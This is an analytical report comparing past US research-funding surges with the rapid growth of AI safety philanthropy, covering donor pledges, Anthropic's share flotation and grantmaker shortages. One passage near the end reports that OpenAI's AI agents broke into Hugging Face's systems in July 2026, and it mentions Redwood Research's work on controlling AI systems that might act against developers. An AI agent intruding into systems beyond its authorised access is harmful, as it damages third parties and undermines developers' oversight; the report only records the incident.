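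The surge in energy research ended for two reasons. President Reagan, who took office in 1981, argued that companies, not the government, should bring new energy technology to market. Oil prices then fell for several years and collapsed in 1986, which removed most of the public pressure for alternatives. Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation that year. By the late 1980s federal funding for energy research had lost more than half of its purchasing power, though the exact figure depends on which programmes count as energy research.

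Solar researchers were among those hurt by the Reagan cuts. The Solar Energy Research Institute in Colorado, which had opened in 1977, lost its director and much of its staff in the first year of the cuts. It survived and became the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in 1991, so the surge left behind an organisation that could expand when interest returned. The large demonstration plants were harder to save because a half-finished plant is of little use.

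Energy is the least useful of these cases for judging how a surge affects scientific careers. Much of the money went to plants and equipment, which a government can stop buying without stranding a generation of students. Many energy researchers were engineers who could work for oil, chemical or electricity companies. But those companies were cutting their own research when oil was cheap, so these jobs were hardest to get when researchers most needed them.

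### The surges compared

| Surge | Length of rise | Length of training | Alternative employers | Steepness of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics after Sputnik | About 13 years | About 5 years for a PhD | Defence contractors and weapons laboratories, which relied on the same federal money | New PhDs down 47% in nine years |
| Energy research after 1973 | About 6 years | About 5 years for a PhD, less for most engineers | Oil, chemical and electricity companies, some of them also cutting back | Federal spending down by more than half in real terms within about ten years |
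| NIH doubling | 5 years | More than 5 years for a PhD, often followed by a postdoc | Drug and biotechnology companies, which grew until about 2008 | Budget down 8% in real terms over four years |
| 2009 stimulus | 2 years | As for the doubling, so too long for the surge to train anyone | Drug and biotechnology companies, during a recession | Yearly budget down about 14% when the extra money ended |

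The last column mixes money and people, so it gives only a rough ranking. It also understates the NIH's difficulties. The 8% fall is small compared with the others, but the success rate for R01s fell by nearly a third.

In every case the federal government paid for most of the growth and then stopped, for reasons that had more to do with relations with Moscow, the price of oil and the state of the federal budget than with the quality of the research. The people who had joined most recently usually bore the consequences, because they had neither permanent posts nor a record that would help them compete.

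Fewer of the surges produced a surplus of graduates. It appeared in physics and biomedicine, where the rise lasted long enough to draw in several years of new PhD students and the government paid for graduate training. The stimulus instead produced a surplus of grant applications, and the surge in energy research mostly left unfinished projects. A slow rise did not by itself prevent a collapse, since physics grew for thirteen years after Sputnik and still had the worst one. The accelerator model predicts a smaller drop after slower growth only if funding then stays level, but the government was cutting the money that had supported physicists.

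The range of possible employers also seems to matter. Engineering PhDs multiplied almost as fast as physics PhDs just after the war, but fell by 30% in the 1970s, while physics PhDs fell by 47%. Engineers could work for more kinds of employer, which may explain part of the gap, though two fields are too few to be sure.

All four surges are well known partly because they ended badly, and historians and economists are more likely to study surges like these than ones that ended quietly. Kaiser chose physics because it was the extreme case, and he writes that the postwar booms and busts in biology, computer science and psychology came later and were smaller. Freeman and Van Reenen mention smaller bursts of federal money for the Moon landings, cancer and nanotechnology, none of which has the NIH doubling's reputation for causing damage. The four cases probably exaggerate how often surges go wrong,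 though they can still show how it happens.

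## When money arrives, do researchers change their work or only its label?

Training newcomers is a slow way to enlarge a field, because a PhD takes five years or more, but established scientists can apply for a new field's grants as soon as the money appears. Some of them change what they study, which may require new equipment and methods. Others relabel their existing work by describing it in the new field's terms without changing it much. A funder who counts only grants or dollars sees the same growth either way.

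### The price of a new topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. Alongside ordinary grants such as the R01, the NIH sets aside money, roughly $2 million to $3 million at a time, for research on a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. Myers based his estimate on scientists' choices about whether to apply for this money.

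He first measured how far each call was from each scientist's published work. His software compares documents by the terms they share and gives rare terms more weight. Other things equal, a shared term that appears in one in 1,000 documents adds 100 times as much to the score as one that appears in one in 10. Like Freeman and Van Reenen, he then assumed that scientists apply when the expected gain exceeds the cost. In his model, the gain depends on the money on offer, the likely number of rivals and how well the scientist fits the call, and the cost rises with distance from past work. Because calls differ in both money and distance, he could estimate from who applied how much extra money makes up for a given distance.

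Shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much projects vary, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to a draft abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Those figures imply starting funding of about $330,000 a year, close to the average new R01 grant in 2003.

The distance between the projects is small. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing one against the monkey relative of HIV would be a project of average closeness. The scientist would want four times the expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could quadruple it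 by doubling both.

Myers estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%. Changes of that size are common in his data, but none of the NIH's usual grants provides that much money. Scientists need so much partly because a single machine often costs more than $100,000, and partly because their specialised training shapes the ideas they can come up with and judge. Closeness to past work therefore affects the decision to apply far more than money does. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call has about 100 times the effect on that decision that being at the 80th percentile does.

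Scientists who won these grants did change their work for a while. Myers compared winners and losers with equally good proposals, using much the same quirk of NIH budgets that Azoulay and colleagues used to study patents. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The estimate may not carry over to a surge. A budget that grows for years might give scientists reason to expect a career in its subject, which a one-off call does not. But a surge also soon uses up the scientists closest to the topic, and those further away cost more to attract. The choice of topics could also bias the estimate. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, which suggests that the calls cover subjects scientists already tend to avoid. Calls that answer requests from Congress may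 instead favor subjects with more scientific promise.

Myers found signs that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, whose work may more than make up for the extra cost.

How much researchers change their work also depends on how the funder writes the call. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won clean-energy grants with similar scientists who did not. The winners' later papers moved closer to the subject of the grant. They moved most under ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency that seeks out scientists from outside clean energy, and less under the NSF's general calls.

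Switching fields is difficult even for people with no laboratory to re-equip. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants who change discipline are at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. Switchers who enrol are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research.

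Researchers who relabel their work avoid nearly all the difficulties of changing it, since they need to do little more than rewrite a proposal. They are most tempted to relabel when the new money is plentiful and the limits on what it can fund are vague.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is research on matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. President Clinton made the subject a national initiative in his 2001 budget, after staff at federal agencies had spent several years planning it. The table uses figures from *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a chapter of a 2002 review by the National Research Council.

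| Budget year | Federal total | Increase | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $270m | $15m | Agencies were already counting this work before the initiative |
| 2001 | $464m | $194m | First year of the initiative |
| 2002 | $605m | $141m | Officials attributed 25–30% to reclassified or reallocated research |
| 2003 (request) | $710m | $105m | Officials said only the NSF and the NIH had any new money |

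If the work that agencies were counting in 2000 continued, it made up more than half of the initiative's first budget. Reclassified or reallocated money came to between $35 million and $42 million in 2002, and the 2003 request relied on it much more heavily. The NSF and the NIH accounted for only $24 million of the proposed increase, so at least three-quarters of the increase was not new money. These estimates come from officials running the initiative, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

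However, the officials did not separate reclassified money from reallocated money. Reclassifying a chemistry grant changes only its heading, while closing a chemistry programme to open one in nanotechnology changes what scientists do and takes money from chemistry. The figures are therefore only an upper limit on relabelling by agencies.

Scientists were relabelling as well. A contributor to Slate (2016) quoted a colleague who called "nanotechnology" "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and wrote that chemists, physicists and materials scientists became nanotechnologists almost overnight, "at least in public". This evidence is anecdotal, but the official definition made relabelling easy, because much existing science concerned things of the right size. *On the novelty of nanotechnology* illustrates this with the report that prepared the initiative, which uses the word "new" 73 times in its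 28 introductory pages, although its writers conceded that photography and catalysis were "old" nanotechnologies.

Nanotechnology was also a real field, not just a label. *Nanotechnology as a Field of Science* (2009) treats it as already established in the 1990s, and its map of citations between journals puts six specialist nanotechnology journals in the middle of a group of 38. The initiative's funding did more than relabel existing work. It included plans for ten research centres, each receiving about $3 million a year for five years. The initiative's shared instruments and laboratories became important enough that in 2025 a National Academies panel urged Congress to rename it the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

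Nanotechnology funding peaked at $1.91 billion in 2010 and was 25% lower by 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. It recovered to $2.25 billion in 2024, but consumer prices had risen more than 40% since the peak. Totals from different years are hard to compare because they add up whatever each agency reports as nanotechnology, and NASA now reports work that it did not report before. The Council's list of achievements includes metal organic frameworks, porous materials that chemists first made in the late 1980s and whose development won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

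The looseness of the label "nanotechnology" may have made the decline after 2010 easier to bear. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, a nanoscientist considered what would happen if the word went out of fashion and the grants dried up. The nanoscientist's first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would relabel their work again. That was a guess, but a chemist who had only borrowed the word could return to ordinary chemistry grants, whereas a physicist trained for a weapons laboratory in 1970 had fewer places to go.

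It also ties the field to the budgets of its parent agencies. For 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.45 billion for nanotechnology, 36% less than in 2024. The NIH's part of that request was 40% lower, almost exactly the cut proposed for the NIH as a whole.

### Did government money "derail" nanotechnology?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss risks from AI, argued against NSF funding for AI safety in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that funders like the NSF distort the incentives of fields they enter, and that he thought nanotechnology "ended up derailed in this kind of way". He added that several people he knew in AI alignment had taken government money and regretted it. He called the comment a "very very rough outline" and gave no evidence for his claim about nanotechnology.

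Habryka's claim that nanotechnology was derailed has some support if the field had been heading towards Eric Drexler's vision, which is the likeliest candidate. Drexler, the engineer who popularised the word in the 1980s, imagined tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. *Nano a gigantic label* (2003) reported that little, if any, of the new money was going to projects like his. In the same article Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject, said that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and "dressing (their research) up" as nano. *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers*, the 2002 review, said that the usual way of judging proposals tends to favour incremental ideas and goals that are easy to reach, which would have counted against Drexler's.

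But the money did not divert most of the scientists who received it, because they had never worked on Drexler's machines. The initiative paid for research they were already doing, or something close to it. Many of them also doubted the machines on scientific grounds. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued publicly that the machines could not work. Congress asked for a study of the question, and in 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve. To show that the NSF derailed this research, Habryka would need some reason to think that it would have attracted scientists and money without the initiative, since it had attracted few scientists and little money in the 1990s.

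The money did attach Drexler's word to other people's work, which probably made it harder for anyone with his aims to explain a proposal to a funder. The finding by Popp and colleagues on general NSF calls also suggests a milder version of Habryka's worry. If such calls change scientists' work relatively little, they are unlikely to distort it, but they can fill a small field with people whose research has hardly moved towards it. A call that names its problems precisely, with reviewers who know them, should reduce that risk.

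### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, anthrax spores mailed to American journalists and senators killed five people. NIH spending on biodefence, or research on germs that could be used as weapons, rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion in 2003. Most of the increase came in the last year of the NIH doubling, when it accounted for more than a third of the agency's growth.

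Unlike nanotechnology, biodefence had a list of named organisms, so scientists could not join the field just by redescribing work on something else. More than 750 microbiologists objected to biodefence's effect on their field in an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the NIH's director, which *Science* published in March 2005. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. The signatories argued that the agency was pulling scientists away from germs that mattered more for public health and towards ones that rarely infect anyone in the United States.

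They supported this with grant counts. Between 1996 and 2000, the NIH's infectious disease institute awarded 33 grants that mentioned anthrax, plague or one of a few similar diseases. From 2001 to January 2005, it awarded 497. Between the two periods, grants for other disease-causing microbes fell by 27%, and grants for the harmless microbes that biologists use to study basic processes fell by 41%.

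These comparisons overstate the shift. The earlier period covers five years and the later one only a little over four, so the number of awards would have fallen by nearly a fifth even at a steady rate. Searching for disease names also counts any grant that mentions anthrax, including one whose applicant added the word to improve the odds of funding. Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who ran the infectious disease institute, replied that Congress had added the biodefence money to the existing budget, so it had taken nothing from other research. That answers the complaint about money better than the one about people, because a bacteriologist who wrote an anthrax proposal in 2003 had less time for tuberculosis even if the anthrax money was new.

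In a 2010 article, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined who published on anthrax and Ebola. After 2002, more scientists published more papers and newcomers arrived faster, so the money did draw people into the research itself. But authors also left at a higher rate than in a comparison field, which fits Myers's finding that redirected scientists tend to drift back. The number of papers per million dollars of funding fell by a factor of two to five. Dias and colleagues wanted to know whether new security rules, which made work with dangerous germs slower and more expensive, had harmed research. Their data can't separate the effects of those rules from the effects of such rapid growth.

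The laboratories lasted longer than many of the newcomers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the number of sealed, specially ventilated laboratories where scientists handle dangerous germs. The number registered at the second-highest level of containment rose from roughly 400 in 2004 to more than 1,300 in 2008. Some of that increase may reflect better registration, but the auditors found that no federal agency was responsible for determining how many the country needed. Boston University finished a laboratory of the highest level in 2008 but could not use it for the most dangerous germs until 2018, after lawsuits and safety reviews.

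More laboratories also meant more people with access to the germs. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still dispute the finding. If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that prompted the increase in biodefence laboratories.

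### Alzheimer's research after 2015

In 2012 the American government set a goal of finding effective ways to treat and prevent Alzheimer's disease by 2025. Large funding increases began with the 2016 budget. NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose about sixfold, from about $630 million in 2015 to about $3.8 billion in 2024. It grew about 22% a year for nine years, faster than during the NIH doubling and for nearly twice as long.

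In 2015, dementia research had too few scientists to spend that much, so the National Institute on Aging, which manages most of the money, looked for them elsewhere. It has reported that a substantial minority of its new Alzheimer's grants went to people who had never held one, some early in their careers and others established in another field. For several years it also funded Alzheimer's proposals with review scores too weak for its other programmes, which raised applicants' chances of getting a grant without making the grants larger.

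From 2018, the NIH went further by offering supplements to scientists with grants on other subjects so that they could add work on Alzheimer's. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. The supplements came close to that, and they were cheap compared with his estimates. A cell biologist could try working on the disease for a year without giving up an existing project.

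The same offers encouraged relabelling. A scientist who studied ageing in blood vessels could add an experiment on dementia and compete under the easier cutoff. The NIH categorises its spending with software that searches project descriptions for particular terms, so such a project could count towards the Alzheimer's total. The lack of an earlier Alzheimer's grant is also weak evidence that a scientist has changed field. A better test would compare scientists' papers before and after the award, as Popp and colleagues did for clean energy.

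Congress has kept funding at its new level so far, but growth has almost stopped. Since 2023 Congress has added at most about $100 million a year, under 3%, which is roughly enough to keep up with research costs. The National Institute on Aging has tightened its funding cutoffs because grants from the years of rapid growth still take up much of its budget. A cell biologist who took a one-year supplement can go back to cell biology without much loss, but researchers who rebuilt their laboratories around dementia now have to renew their grants in a larger field whose budget buys no more than it did in 2023.

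## How fast is money for AI safety growing, and how firm is it?

Congress paid for the NIH doubling and for the later growth in Alzheimer's research, so the amounts each field received were public. AI safety relies mainly on private donors, who publish less and can change their minds. In 2025 they awarded the field roughly half a billion dollars, and they may have planned three times as much for 2026. Separately, the AI company Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised shares worth more than $200 billion to public causes. Nobody yet knows how much of that will go to AI safety.

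### Money awarded and money planned

AI safety is a small field. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who counts the staff of AI safety organisations, estimated that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest did policy or other work.

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its grants for technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. By comparison, the NIH's budget grew by 16.5% in 2003, the last year of its doubling.

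One rough tally from the summer of 2026 covers policy as well as technical work. It gives these figures for the six largest funders:

| Funder | Awarded in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | A rough estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60m | $350m | The first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | $0 | $250m | A quarter of its planned spending on all causes |
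| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | Its own stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m | The middle of its announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy | $10m | $20m | A rough estimate |

The six add up to about $535 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026. The 2025 total is fairly solid, because most of it comes from published grants. But funders count a grant when they award it, and the recipient may spend it over several years.

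The 2026 total is much less firm. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects to give away $2 billion that year, about half of it through the global health charity GiveWell, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. AI safety would reach $1 billion only if it received all of the other half, leaving nothing for animal welfare and Coefficient's other causes, so the true figure is probably well below $1 billion.

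The total Longview has directed rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, but a few large gifts could explain the jump and may not recur. Longview also recommends grants that others make, so some of this money may also be counted under another funder.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the most speculative. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across four areas. One of them, AI resilience, includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. An even split would give that area $250 million, but when the tally appeared, the foundation had two people working on AI and had announced only $130 million in grants for all four areas.

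Governments contribute less. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, the government and its partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the total to £27 million and chosen 60 projects. That total is about equal to a single $36.6 million grant that Coefficient made in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes.

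### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good and has long considered AI safety one of them.

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes how Anthropic's shares could reach charity. The company gave 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

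Employees can also pledge shares, and about half do. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Assuming a share price of $95, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion, which would be an average match of about 2.3 to 1.

The seven Anthropic co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The Associated Press valued that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have yet to settle the amounts, dates and recipients.

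All these gifts consist of shares, so their value changes every day. A month before the flotation, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' pledge at the last price private investors had paid. The offer price then raised it by about 40%. Once trading began on 19 November, the shares opened at $111.50 and fell below $83 on the fourth trading day, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. They touched $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Scaling the estimates above to those prices gives the following values:

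| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employee pledges and company match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low of 25 November) | $63bn | $59bn | $100bn |
| $83 (offer price) | $70bn | $66bn | $112bn |
| $121.04 (close on 3 December) | $102bn | $97bn | $163bn |

The combined value rose from about $220 billion to about $360 billion in eight days, an increase of more than 250 times what the six largest AI safety funders awarded in all of 2025. It could fall by as much just as quickly.

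### When donors can sell

Most of the shares are under lockup, meaning existing owners have agreed not to sell them for a set time after the company goes public. Anthropic's lockup ends in stages, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors. Owners may sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December 2026, and three further releases by 2 February 2027 bring the total to about 1.3 billion. The largest release comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027, and no later than 17 May.

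Employees face extra limits. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The founders' lockup can last until November 2027, although they may be able to sell some shares about six months earlier.

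The lockup prevents many employees from selling or donating most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Donors can delay longer by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already promised to charity. These funds have no yearly minimum payout, so a donor can take the tax deduction in 2027 and choose a charity in 2035.

The Public Benefit Fund has even fewer constraints on timing. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the fund, unlike an American charitable foundation, doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year or publish its tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work but has announced no timetable for grants.

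### What the money is for

None of the three sources sets aside money specifically for AI safety. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits, make direct payments to particular groups and help with AI's effects on jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which some people in AI safety consider the most urgent work.

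Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million to placing early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as policy spending separate from its charity.

Employees and founders can choose where to give, and charities working on many other causes are seeking their donations. KSL's report describes preparations by GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and by the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. The US Treasury Secretary said that at least one co-founder would donate to a savings scheme for American children. Some of the founders will very likely give to AI safety, since concern about AI's risks led them to start the company, but none has said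 how much.

If the founders kept their pledge, with their shares valued at the offer price, spent the money over twenty years and gave just a tenth of it to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, slightly more than the six largest funders together awarded in 2025. If they gave nothing, the field would still be better funded than in 2024, because Coefficient and Longview had expanded before the flotation.

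### The same shares behind several funders

A fall in the value of AI companies would reduce what most of the large AI safety funders can give, including some that look independent of one another. Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth comes mostly from Facebook, but they invested early in Anthropic and moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI.

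According to The Next Web, one consequence is that if the value of AI companies fell sharply, money for investigating AI incidents could shrink when people most wanted those investigations. One such investigation began after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient's grant had helped to keep running, as one of two outside investigators. The Next Web's worry may be too gloomy for the next few years, because a foundation that has already sold its shares can keep giving after a crash. But it applies fully to donors who still hold their shares, including nearly everyone at Anthropic until the lockups end.

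Relying on one large funder creates a similar risk. In early 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and that many organisations relied on them for about 80% of their budgets. By then their foundation had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks. Groups that lose this funding could lose most of their income even if the field's total stays the same.

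### The FTX Future Fund

The field has already lost one large source of money suddenly. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support AI safety, protection against pandemics and other work meant to benefit the long-term future. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

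The fund spent quickly by giving more than 100 people their own budgets to award grants, and these regrantors made most of the individual awards. Some recipients left jobs or started organisations, relying on the promised grants.

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not repay them because it had passed much of their money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, less than nine months after the fund's launch. In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

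Grantees who had received only part of their money lost the rest. Some who had been paid in full faced demands to return it, because the lawyers managing the bankruptcy were collecting assets for FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to pay back about $27 million, roughly everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

Replacement money was hard to find. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it, but it also paused most new commitments in AI and other long-term work while it reassessed what it could afford. Facebook's parent company had lost about two-thirds of its stock market value that year, so the field's two biggest funders weakened together. The extra people who had joined the field were then competing for roughly the earlier amount of money. Nobody counted how many came to regret their career decisions.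 One participant in a later online discussion guessed hundreds, which is plausible for a fund with 262 awards.

Anthropic's shares trade on a public exchange, under disclosure rules that FTX avoided, and a charity that receives them has little reason to fear that a court will take them back. A repeat of FTX's fraud is unlikely, but donations could more easily fall short of expectations again, because nobody can enforce the founders' promise to give and the shares can lose a third of their value in a week.

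FTX owned about 8% of Anthropic. Its bankruptcy lawyers sold that stake in 2024 to help repay customers. The sale raised about $1.3 billion, roughly ten times what the Future Fund had committed by June 2022.

### Too few people to give it away

Coefficient's technical safety team had three people investigating grants in late 2025, which works out to about $47 million in awards per person for the year. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants seriously. In 2009, the NIH called on more than 18,000 scientists to judge one round of Challenge Grants, though each gave only a small part of their time.

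| Money for AI safety in a year | Per grantmaker, if there are 60 | Per grantmaker, if there are 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $535m (awarded in 2025) | $9m | $18m |
| $1.75bn (expected for 2026) | $29m | $58m |

The best evidence that a shortage of grantmakers holds back spending comes from Coefficient. When its technical team tripled in size, its grants grew almost as much, and Hazell says the value of a typical dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been scarce, the new staff should have ended up funding worse ones. Coefficient also said in its review of 2024 that it was spending on technical safety too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior people. Tyler John, a former Coefficient grantmaker, recalls that proposals probably good enough to fund were turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them.

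These claims come from grantmakers, who may overrate the need for people like themselves. Coefficient was also judging its own grants, many of them less than a year old, and the value of research can take much longer to become clear. But the comparison between 2024 and 2025 is hard to dismiss, since a team short of good projects would have had little reason to hire.

The shortage has probably eased a little. The tally of funders lists about 110 staff who work on AI safety grants and related tasks across eleven organisations, 70 of them at Coefficient. Many of the 110 do administrative or research work, so the figure is consistent with Hazell's estimate. Anthropic's donors will still have to get advice from the same few people or give without it.

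### A model of when the field could use the money

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a model published on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, starts with the wealth behind the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic founders' pledge. It estimates how much of that wealth the owners can sell, how much they will pay out each year and how much will go to AI safety narrowly defined. It then compares the result with the amount the field could use well, its absorptive capacity.

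In the central case, money for the field rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion in 2028. Its capacity doesn't catch up until 2033, and by then there is a surplus of about $20 billion, which donors must hold back or spend on enlarging the field. By 2035 the field could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what is available.

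The model's author calls it a scenario, not a forecast, and its results depend mostly on a few assumptions. In the model, the founders give AI safety $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of their $78.3 billion pool. If they gave away 10% of the pool each year, nearly half of that would have to go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's pool is almost three times as large but supplies less, because the model assumes that only 1.4% of it goes to AI safety each year. Neither rate comes from a commitment by the donors.

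The model also makes an optimistic assumption about how fast the field can grow. Capacity has to rise by an average of 49% a year to get from $0.92 billion to $14.86 billion in seven years. NIH spending on Alzheimer's research grew less than half as fast, even with looser standards and recruits from other subjects. AI safety starts from a much smaller base, which makes fast growth easier at first, but it is harder to see how that growth would continue once the field had thousands of researchers to train and supervise.

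But the model's starting point looks too low. It puts spending at $0.22 billion in 2025, less than half of the $535 million that the six funders awarded. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the funders' total includes policy work and grants that last several years. The model's figure works out to $200,000 for each of McAleese's 1,100 people, which is a believable cost for a researcher, while the funders' total works out to almost $490,000. If even two-thirds of the $1.75 billion expected for 2026 is real and the field uses it well, the field will already have passed the capacity that the model projects for 2028.

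The other side of the calculation has changed since July. The model leaves Anthropic's employees out of its yearly total, predates the Public Benefit Fund, and values the founders' pledge at the private price. Under the same assumptions, the pledge would bring in about $5.3 billion a year at the offer price and about $7.7 billion at the price of 3 December.

The jump in 2028 is consistent with the lockups on the founders' shares, the last of which should end by November 2027. At $200,000 a person, $6.84 billion would pay for about 34,000 people, roughly thirty times as many as worked in the field in 2025. Part of the money could go to computing power, since experiments on large AI models are expensive, but the field would still have to find researchers to run them.

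## Which of these effects should AI safety expect?

AI safety trains newcomers in months and relies mainly on private donors, so the problems that followed the NIH doubling may take a different form there. These are the differences that matter most:

| | Biomedicine | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | More than five years for a PhD, then usually a postdoc; the average age at a first R01 is 42 | A fellowship of about three months, sometimes extended by six months or more |
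| Other employers | Drug and biotechnology companies | AI companies and the rest of the software industry |
| Saving between years | Congress votes on the budget every year, and the NIH has to commit nearly all of it in that year | Foundations and donors can hold money back for years |
| Dependence on a few funders | One dominant government agency | One couple supplied more than half of the charitable money in early 2025 |
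| Age of institutions | Long-established universities and medical schools, with income from tuition and hospitals | Young nonprofits; the oldest of 17 training programmes in a recent audit dates from 2018 |

A good programmer can become a junior researcher in three months, but learning to choose research questions and supervise others still takes years. Donors can save money for later, but that helps the field only if they do. AI safety, like biomedicine, relies on one big funder, but a private donor can change course without warning, whereas Congress debates the NIH's budget in public.

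### More trainees than jobs

During the doubling, professors could hire trainees at once, but universities were slow to create permanent posts. AI safety has a similar imbalance. Its training posts are mostly fellowships, short research placements that a funder can set up within months. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed three years of writing about hiring in the field for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice as many people as worked full-time in AI safety in 2025.

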